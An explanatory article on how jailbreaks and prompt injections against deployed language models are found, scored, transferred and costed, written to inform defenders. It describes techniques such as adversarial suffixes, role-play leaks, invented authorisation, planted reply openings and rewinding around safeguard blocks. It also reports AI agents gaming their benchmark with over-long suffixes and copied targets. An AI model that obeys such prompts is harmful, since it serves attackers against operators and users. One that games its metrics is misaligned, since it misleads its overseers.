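# How adversarial prompts are found, and how to harden a deployed AI model against them

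## What a deployed model instance is and what an attacker can see of it

An adversarial prompt is a text that makes a language model do what its developer or operator has tried to prevent. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with harmful tasks as readily as with harmless ones, so developers train them to refuse certain requests, and the businesses that use them add instructions and filters. People keep finding wordings that get past these measures, some out of curiosity or as paid testers, others for profit. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on models sold as online services, cites a study of underground markets that found 212 malicious services. These services either reached public models through adversarial prompts or used uncensored models.

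Nobody knows how to rule such prompts out. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote in June 2026 that it is probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks (single reusable prompts that work on most harmful requests in a domain). Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. How slow and costly they are to find depends on the specific running system under attack and its settings.

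The developer trains the model and often runs it on its own servers. The operator builds an application on top of the model, such as a bank's help desk or a school's homework tutor, and the user types into that application. An instance is one running deployment of a model, and its state is everything inside it that shapes its replies. Even if the help desk and the tutor use the same model, they are separate instances because their instructions and records differ.

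### From prompt to reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the end of the text. This process repeats on the longer text until the reply is complete.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

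probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

Suppose a model is choosing between two openings, one that begins a refusal and has a score of 4, and one that begins a helpful answer and has a score of 1. It picks the helpful opening about 0.25% of the time at temperature 0.5, 4.7% at temperature 1, and 18% at temperature 2. An unchanged model can therefore refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt later.

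All the text in the prompt goes through this one computation, whoever wrote it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a database can keep commands separate from stored data, while a language model only predicts the next token. Zhou and colleagues similarly observe that the operator's instructions, the user's text and fetched documents are supposed to have different privileges, but nothing in current models enforces the difference. Training can make a model favour the operator's instructions most of the time, but an attacker needs only one case where it doesn't.

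### The parts of an instance's state

| Part | What it holds | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers that training sets | The developer, or anyone who runs a copy | Days to months |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that fit the model to a task | The developer, or an operator through a fine-tuning service | Hours to days |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions, placed before the user's text | The operator | At the next request |
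| Memory | The conversation so far, saved notes, fetched documents, tool results | The operator's software, the user, and outsiders whose text the software fetches | With every message |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and the other rules for drawing tokens | Whoever runs the model, and sometimes the operator | At the next request |

The table applies wherever the model runs, but what the operator can change depends on where it runs. An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it in-house can change everything in the table, while one who rents a model through an API (a programming interface over the internet) cannot change the weights.

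Attackers can sometimes change the slow parts too. Fine-tuning services let customers adjust a model with their own examples, and Zhou and colleagues recount that researchers used OpenAI's service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Developers also use the fast parts to make repairs. When testing showed worse handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm in Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its own chat site, claude.ai. Operators who use the same weights through the API write their own system prompts, so they don't get that repair.

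AI developers have recently been removing customers' control over sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for programmers, tells them to omit temperature and a related setting from their requests. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude has ignored these settings since Opus 4.7.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models, outside the state, that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Fable 5 has them for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted for approved customers, so what someone can extract from the same weights depends heavily on the safeguards around them. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes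 block harmless requests (false positives), and reported at launch that they fired in under 5% of sessions.

An attacker may have to get past both the model and a classifier, since a forbidden answer from the model is useless to the attacker if the classifier blocks it. Keeping the two separate is convenient for the defender, who can deploy a new classifier without changing the model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

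A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt with which a user gets a model to give help it was trained or set up to refuse. For example, a homework tutor's system prompt forbids it to give final answers, but a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the tutor includes the answers in the play.

In a prompt injection, the adversarial text is in material that the model processes for its user, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview. The model follows this instruction, and the recruiter may never notice.

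The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in an injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly aim to produce content that is harmful to the public, while injections mostly target a specific user's data, files or accounts. An injected instruction can do little in a system that only writes text, but much more in one that can send email. Some writers use "prompt injection" for both kinds of attack, and Zhou and colleagues call it direct injection when a user overrides the operator's instructions.

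### What an attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues sort attackers into three levels of access. At the highest level, an attacker has the model's full weights and can run it privately, inspect every intermediate value, and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower the score of the reply the attacker wants. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

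Below that is access to replies with scores, where the attacker sends prompts and gets back text along with the probabilities behind it. With replies only, the attacker gets just the text. The difference matters because scores let the attacker compare prompts that fail. If two prompts produce the same polite refusal, the scores might show that the helpful opening had a 0.1% chance after one and a 4% chance after the other, so the attacker knows which to improve. Without scores, the two failures look identical. Search methods differ mainly in how they use this kind of signal or work without it.

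Commercial interfaces have moved towards returning only the model's reply. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that used returned probabilities to reconstruct one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20. Providers then restricted the features that had made it possible. The GPT-6.2 guide tells programmers to remove requests for token probabilities, along with the temperature setting. Providers can also hide the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* rules out returning the raw reasoning, so callers get either a summary or nothing.

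An attacker can still obtain some information. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the API response identifies the classifier. This helps honest programmers handle the refusal, but it also lets an attacker distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself. Zhou and colleagues report that simple text queries reliably extract system prompts, even from commercial products. They also describe a tool, LLMmap, that can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the system prompt is unknown.

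That last result means that limiting an attacker to replies protects a model less than it seems to. If the eight exchanges point to an open-weight model, the attacker can download the weights and has to guess only the adapter, the system prompt and the memory. An operator who runs an open model should assume that attackers already have the weights, which are the largest part of the state.

Attackers with an API account can also control more of the prompt than users of a finished application can. They write the system prompt and can write the model's earlier replies too. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that previous assistant messages need not have come from Claude. Someone who plants an injection usually has less access and may never see a reply, only whether the planted instruction took effect. But if the target product is on public sale, that person can open an account and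 test the injection there first.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Most instances begin every conversation from the same state. By default, for example, Anthropic's API doesn't store conversations between requests, so the operator's software resends the full history each time. An option in beta lets the API store a conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.

A failed attempt stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation and may make later replies more guarded. The attacker can remove it by opening a new conversation or, through an API, by deleting the failed exchange from the history and continuing from the point before it. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that worked this way over 400 turns, restarting and rewinding whenever a safeguard blocked it. After each restart the attacker had one more result to learn from, while the weights,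 adapters and system prompt were unchanged.

Unlike people who handle money, language models do not acquire defences from repeated interactions. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, 2026) compares a language model with a drive-through worker whom a customer asks for the contents of the cash drawer. One of the worker's defences is remembering who has helped and who has cheated in the past. A clerk who has turned away a false auditor in the morning will be suspicious of the next auditor that afternoon, and will probably have warned the rest of the shift. A fraudster can tell a model instance the auditor story a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and the instance will not remember any of the earlier attempts.

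Some applications do save notes about a user from one conversation to the next, but an attacker can avoid notes tied to one account by opening another. Companies also keep records. Anthropic, for example, retains all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. A prompt that worked once will probably keep working until a person or an automatic online learning process uses those records to change the model, its classifiers or the attacker's access.

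### Attack success rate, per attempt and per goal

The attack success rate measures how often attacks work, but the term has two meanings. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the published figures reflect the share of attack goals achieved, where a goal is one harmful request that the attacker may have tried many times.

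Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten goals, and five of the hundred attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The success rate per goal is 10% if all five successes were on the same goal, and 50% if they were on five different goals.

More attempts raise the success rate per goal even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts when p is 1%. They also gave Llama 2, a small open-weight model, 50 harmful requests in plain wording with no tricks. Their main automated judge counted no successes when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, the judge counted at least one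 success on half of them, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. The model is old and the sample is small, but testing each request only once would have suggested that the model never fails.

Mixing up the two rates can also make one attack look far better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method could pick a success from 392 replies per goal, while the established one had only one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

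The same arithmetic applies to tests of attackers who learn. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tested attacking models against defending models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could study all earlier replies, while the defender treated each message as a new interaction. The success rate was between 0 and 1% for the attacker's first message and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so these figures do not show how much of the rise came from learning and how much from persistence, though a real attacker can use both. The averages also hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 8.3% of contests overall but in 60% of those in one scenario, where attacks on two rival models succeeded in 7%.

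## How attackers search for prompts that work

Nearly all searches for adversarial prompts, whether run by a person or a program, repeat four steps that Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes some candidate prompts, tries them on the model and rates the results, keeps the best ones, and uses them to guide the next batch.

A pupil could search this way for a prompt that gets the homework tutor to reveal its answer key. The tutor refuses nine of the pupil's first ten requests but answers one with a worked solution missing only the last line. The pupil writes ten variations on that request, keeps the best, and repeats the process. The tutor starts every conversation in the same state, so what the pupil learns from one batch still applies to the next.

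A program that searches for adversarial prompts needs some way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues point out that if its score is only success or failure, it cannot measure progress and is essentially guessing at random. Attackers therefore look for a finer measure, such as how likely the model was to give a helpful answer, or a score out of ten from another language model that reads the reply.

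These measures can be wrong. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a 2026 conference talk, Jain warned that keyword matching and simple language-model judges frequently count safe refusals as successful attacks. Search programs also exploit flaws in their own scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program could choose both the prompt and the text that the target model had to produce. It got high scores by repeating one string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text, but it had found no weakness in the defence.

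### The main families

| Method | Access it needs | Feedback it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | The model's weights | Gradients, then the exact score of each candidate | Slow, and impossible to run directly on a model with secret weights |
| Random search on output scores | Replies with probabilities | Probability of a helpful opening | Has nothing to work with if the provider hides probabilities |
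| Rewriting by a second language model | Replies only | The text of the reply, often with a rating | Starts again for every new goal |
| Evolutionary search | Replies only | A rating for each prompt in a pool | Tends to stall, and varies from run to run |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies only, but a great many | A reward for each success | Learns nothing until some attempt succeeds |
| Human trial and error | Replies only | Whatever the person notices | Slow and expensive, and skill varies widely |

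Real attacks often combine these methods. For example, an evolutionary search may use a language model to write its variations, and a person may finish a prompt that a program started.

### Gradients and probabilities

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known gradient method. They left the harmful request as it was and added a suffix, a string of 20 tokens that usually looks like nonsense. The search concentrates on the first words of the reply, because a model that has begun by agreeing to help will usually go on to do so. If x is the whole prompt and t is an opening that agrees to the request, the program tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

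loss = −log(probability of t given x).

At each step, the program uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a token can only be replaced whole. So the program picks 512 promising swaps, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps, it evaluates 256,000 candidates to find 20 tokens.

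In the hardest test, the model had to output an exact harmful sentence. The method succeeded for 88% of sentences on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama 2, two small open-weight models. The best earlier method succeeded for 25% and 3%. A single suffix fitted to 25 harmful requests also worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2.

Those models and that 2023 search method are now outdated, and the method is important mainly as a starting point for newer algorithms. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that gradient attacks on language models were still unreliable, and generally recommended methods that work on ordinary text.

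Random search needs no gradients. The program changes part of the prompt's suffix at random, sends the prompt, and keeps the change if the model has become more likely to begin its reply helpfully. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* combined this with a hand-written template, sometimes adapted to the model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack had a 100% success rate on twelve models, including GPT-4o and one trained to withstand the gradient method.

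Claude models did not return probabilities, so this search could not run on them. The researchers still reached a 100% success rate, either with prompts they had found on other models or by writing the first words of Claude's reply themselves. Hiding probabilities deprives attackers of a useful signal, but providers should expect them to try other methods.

### Attacks written by language models

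An attacker can use a second language model to read the target's reply, work out why the prompt failed, and rewrite it. In PAIR, an early version of this method from 2023, the second model revises its attempt over several rounds of conversation. TAP, from the same year, explores several revisions at once as a branching tree and drops the weak branches.

Both work on any model that returns text. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, object that they are inefficient because the whole process has to run again for each new case. The attacking model may also refuse to help, as Jain and colleagues note about their own benchmark. Well-equipped attackers can avoid this by using a model without safety training, as Nasr and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

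Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts instead of refining a single one. The program picks a few prompts from the pool, alters or combines them, rates the results, and puts the best ones back. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, one language model wrote the variations and another rated them. The pool kept the best prompt of each length and style, so that one successful type could not fill it.

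That program could send 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, and its results varied a lot between runs. It tried other languages, encodings and fake system messages, but its creators noticed no completely new strategy. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) attributes part of the limitation to requiring fluent, coherent text, which restricts most evolutionary methods to a small part of the space of possible prompts.

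### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning, unlike rewriting and evolutionary search, updates the attacking model's weights, so what the model learns on one case carries over to others. In a common version, the model writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and training makes it more likely to write prompts like those that earned higher rewards than the rest.

The comparison is useless if all the prompts in a group fail, or if all succeed. If each prompt succeeds with probability s and a group contains K prompts, then, as Yin and colleagues calculate,

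chance that a group is useful = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

When s is 10%, 57% of groups of eight are useful, but when s is 0.1%, only 0.8% are. If the attacker never succeeds, it learns nothing, no matter how long the training runs.

Yin and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to write prompt injections for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. Training directly against either model gave a success rate of 0%. They then trained the attacker against progressively harder targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. With ten attempts at each of 560 test cases, the resulting attacker succeeded at least once in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Its success rate per attempt was 69.6% against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

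The jump in difficulty from one target model to the next could not be too large. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5-nano as the first target, the success rate against Luna after the second stage fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. Without Luna as a middle step, the success rate against Terra was 1.6%. The researchers therefore checked before each stage whether the attacker could already sometimes beat the next model.

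A defender who trains an attacker on a new model and sees no successes shouldn't assume the model is robust, because the attacker may have started on too hard a target. A provider that sells several models of different strengths also lets outsiders train an attacker on the weaker models first, then move on to the stronger ones.

OpenAI raises the difficulty in a different way, by training the attacker and its targets together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training that rewards an attacking model for each valid success, and rewards the defending models for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its recent commercial models, so most attackers could not reproduce GPT-Red, and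 OpenAI keeps the model internal.

A trained attacker can end up good at only a few tricks. In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so they added many different defenders. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made attackers more effective but did not automatically make their attacks more varied. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs produced very poor attackers. A defence that stops everything from one trained attacker may therefore have been tested against only a few strategies.

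### People against programs

Human attackers need no special access, and they can use anything they notice in a reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that AI agents would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every one of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates per attempt between 0.5% and 8.5%.

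People can also make a failed automated attack work by rewording the request. When the 2023 gradient method failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of its inventors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one. Zou and colleagues report that nearly all the reworded requests worked.

Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search program with human participants in their competition on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Each scenario gave an AI agent a task, and most also included a defence. The program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 queries each, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

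The human result is collective. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it, and up to several hundred had tried, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The comparison therefore shows that a large, motivated crowd found attacks that one run of the program missed, but it doesn't show that a typical tester would do better than the program.

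Newer programs are much stronger. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attacking model, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from a copy of the competition with 464 participants.

The 13% cannot be compared with the earlier 100%. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one, so the comparison behind the 13% seems to be between individual attacks and does not credit people with the best result from a whole crowd. GPT-Red could also test its drafts on the defending model before submitting one. Testing also helped GPT-5.5, which roughly equalled the human attacks without it and did significantly better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

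GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a live system. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, along with a simulation of the agent to practise on. GPT-Red made many attempts in the simulation, where the live agent's operator would not have seen them. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

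### What an attacker gains from more rounds

Jain and colleagues also recorded how attackers' success grew from round to round in their benchmark, in which attackers learn and defenders have no memory. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, in all 21 scenarios. The defender had a job such as reviewing expense claims or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controlled part of the text it worked on. Each of the 945 contests ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds.

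The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round. These figures come from the full paper and are slightly lower than the 8.3% to 19.0% in the conference abstract.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
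| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The overall success rate was still rising at round 15, so allowing more rounds would probably have produced more successes. The totals also depend on how strict the scoring is. Counting protected text anywhere in the output as a success raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152.

The researchers ran three scenarios to test whether attackers succeed by learning from failed attempts or just by trying repeatedly. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and others could not, but both groups had up to 15 attempts per contest. The attackers with a history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without one won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still clear without them. In these scenarios at least, the attackers succeeded because they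 learned from failed attempts.

Some models learned more from the history than others. With access to it, Opus won 11 of its 18 contests and GPT-5.4 won 2. In a separate experiment at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker that could see its earlier results did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Its advantage was greatest when it had many queries.

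Jain and colleagues also gave the defender a memory of earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, down from 31 of 54 against a defender that started afresh each time. Nearly all of the improvement came from one scenario, extracting tasks from meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 to 1. They fell only from 13 to 11 when the model had to protect a previous user's password, and did not fall at all in a third scenario. Memory can evidently help, but these numbers are too small to predict in which scenarios.

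The choice of attacker matters about as much as the choice of defender. In the main experiment, Opus won 17% of its contests as an attacker, Gemini 12% and GPT-5.4 5%. Against each defender, the three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best of them did alone, but they needed three times as many contests. The software around the model also matters. In a related competition, teams wrote their own attacking programs around the same open-weight model, and the programs' success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points. A test with only one attacker will probably miss attacks that another would find.

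### AI agents that design search algorithms

Researchers have published more than 30 variants of the 2023 gradient method. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents read these methods and wrote better ones. The agents wrote programs that search for adversarial prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. An agent proposed an algorithm, ran it within a fixed computing budget, and used its score to design the next one.

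Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that can serve as a safeguard classifier. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new algorithm got the classifier to pass 80% of them as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. A separate run produced a different algorithm that reached 75%. The existing methods had scored better on the original request but worked less well on new ones.

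Algorithms can also carry over to other models and tasks. In another experiment, the agent developed algorithms to make three small models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model specially trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best existing method reached 82% even after automatic tuning of its settings. However, the goal was modest, since the model only had to print one particular word, not take a harmful action.

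The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. To measure how much, the researchers started some agents with a library of 33 existing methods and their results, and others with only the original 2023 method. The table shows the lowest loss each agent reached on the random-token task.

| Agent | With the library | With only the 2023 method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

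Without the library, neither agent beat automatic tuning of the existing methods, which reached 1.70. The agents in the right-hand column had internet access. Opus used it to find another published method, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the old one.

Even with the library, most of the progress came from combining and tuning known techniques. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. An attacker therefore needs only published methods, computing time and a capable agent. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude.

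The agents also cheated. In one experiment, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. This improved its score on the training request but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that copying the target text into the starting prompt lowered the loss without producing a better search algorithm. Anyone who uses such agents to test a defence has to check the results on cases the agents had no access to.

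All these algorithms need gradients, which require access to the target's weights, so attackers can use them directly only on open-weight models and classifiers. They are useful against a model with secret weights only if prompts found on another model also work on it.

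## Reusing a found prompt, and what an attack costs

Attackers who can reuse a prompt spend less effort per use, because they only have to find it once. How much they can reuse it depends on transfer, which is how well a prompt found on one model or instance works on another. A prompt is more likely to transfer if the new target's state resembles the original's. The attacker may want to reuse it on the same instance, on other instances of the same model, on the model's successor, or on an unrelated model.

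### On the same instance

When an attacker resends a prompt to the same instance, usually only the random draw of tokens differs. A prompt whose wording reliably gets past the model's refusal training will work on most later tries too, but some prompts work once by luck. If an attacker sends one fixed prompt a thousand times and gets a single useful answer, the attacker can keep the answer, but the prompt has only about a 0.1% chance of working on the next try. Anyone who wants a prompt to reuse or sell therefore needs extra tries to check that it is reliable.

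A reliable prompt works until someone fixes the weakness it exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep their best prompts secret. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, likens jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker knows about them.

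### On other instances of the same model

A prompt that works on one instance of a model can fail on another because the system prompt, memory or safeguard classifier is different, or because the attacker can't control the same parts of the input. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) reports tests of three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. All three worked almost every time on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but they needed different kinds of access.

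| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that simulates a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Invented authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Planted opening of the reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the reply |

The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, where an attacker controls all of these. A user of a finished application could send only the public jailbreak unchanged. The researchers did not test it on applications, where an operator's instructions or filters might have stopped it.

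DeepSeek can change the model behind its own API, but not the copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Struppek and colleagues warn that a shared jailbreak can keep working on those copies indefinitely. Operators who run a downloaded copy can still put a safeguard classifier around it, but they have to add it themselves.

### On a successor model

The public jailbreak in the table was made for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and its creator had shared it on social media. In May 2026 Struppek and colleagues sent it unchanged to V4-Pro, and it succeeded on every test request. V4-Pro had refused all the harmful requests when the researchers asked them directly, so a test with plain requests would not have revealed the weakness.

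Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, and all 50 worked.

A newer model can be safer than its predecessor in one area and no safer in others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the same 1,500 prompt templates on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. They counted a template as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful help with at least 75% of the requests in a domain. In biology, the number of universal jailbreaks among the templates an expert had chosen fell from ten to zero. For chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, the numbers were similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

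Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, because providers often block widely circulated wordings. So they wrote new versions of the same techniques. A provider testing a new model against old attacks should do the same, since blocking one wording may leave the technique usable.

### On an unrelated model

Models from different companies differ in weights and training, so a prompt found on one is less certain to work on another. Attackers used to find nonsense suffixes on open-weight models and then use them on commercial ones. Gleave said in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that this works less well now that companies' private training methods differ more.

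In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate small attacking model for each target. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended versions of five open-weight models. Discussing possible misuse, the researchers add that the attackers "don't seem to transfer trivially" to frontier models, but they give no figures, and the frontier models may simply have had stronger safeguards. The attackers also wrote new prompts for each case, so the remark is about reusing a trained attacker on a new target, not resending one prompt.

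Attacks in ordinary language may carry over better than nonsense suffixes. Shah and colleagues had trouble reproducing another team's results with nonsense suffixes, but injections they wrote by hand succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets.

Timm and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they sent identical templates to models from four companies. An experienced tester put together 500 of the templates without tuning them to any one model. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, and 231 were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 116 of the 500 must therefore have worked on both models, though not necessarily in the same domain. None were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Transfer to an unrelated model evidently depends heavily on how well its developer has defended it.

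An attacker with a collection of old jailbreaks can also learn which ones to send. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested this on 15 target models, using algorithms that choose a jailbreak based on how well each has done before. Even with only the ten worst jailbreaks in the collection, the algorithms succeeded about 50% of the time. Choosing at random succeeded about 20% of the time.

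### The price of a first success

The cost of an attack depends on the chance p that one attempt succeeds, the price of an attempt, and the number of places where the attacker can use the result. Setting the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to one half gives the number of attempts needed for even odds:

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 0.69 ÷ p when p is small.

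Suppose that each attempt costs $0.02 and that the prompt, once found, works on 500 deployments of the same model.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Cost of the search | Cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | $1.38 | 0.3 cents |
| 0.1% | 693 | $14 | 3 cents |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | $139 | 28 cents |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs 2,995 attempts, costing about $60, for a 95% chance that at least one works. An attacker who keeps trying until one works will spend $20 on average. Sending the finished prompt to each of the 500 deployments adds 2 cents per deployment.

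A defender can raise the attacker's cost per deployment by lowering p or by making the prompt work on fewer deployments. Cutting p from 0.1% to 0.01% raises that cost from 3 cents to 28 cents. Salting, which changes each instance slightly so that prepared attacks stop working, would have the same effect if it left p unchanged but reduced the number of deployments where the prompt works from 500 to 50. If the attacker had to search separately on all 500 deployments, a 50% chance of success on each would cost about $6,900 in total.

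These are still small sums for a serious attacker, so the number of attempts may matter more than their price. If an operator limited the attacker to 100 attempts a day, 6,932 attempts would take about ten weeks.

The example also leaves out the attacker's working time. At $60 an hour, the three DeepSeek attacks would have cost between $15 and $150 in labour, which is probably more than the queries cost. Reusing a prompt spreads this labour cost over more uses as well.

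The chance that an attempt succeeds is often well above 0.1%, even for recent models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, reports a 1.4% chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public competition in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need 231 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra, and six against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

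But some attempts are more likely to succeed than others. Gray Swan also lists results from 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, yet only 1,179 of the people succeeded even once.

### Why the last few goals take so many attempts

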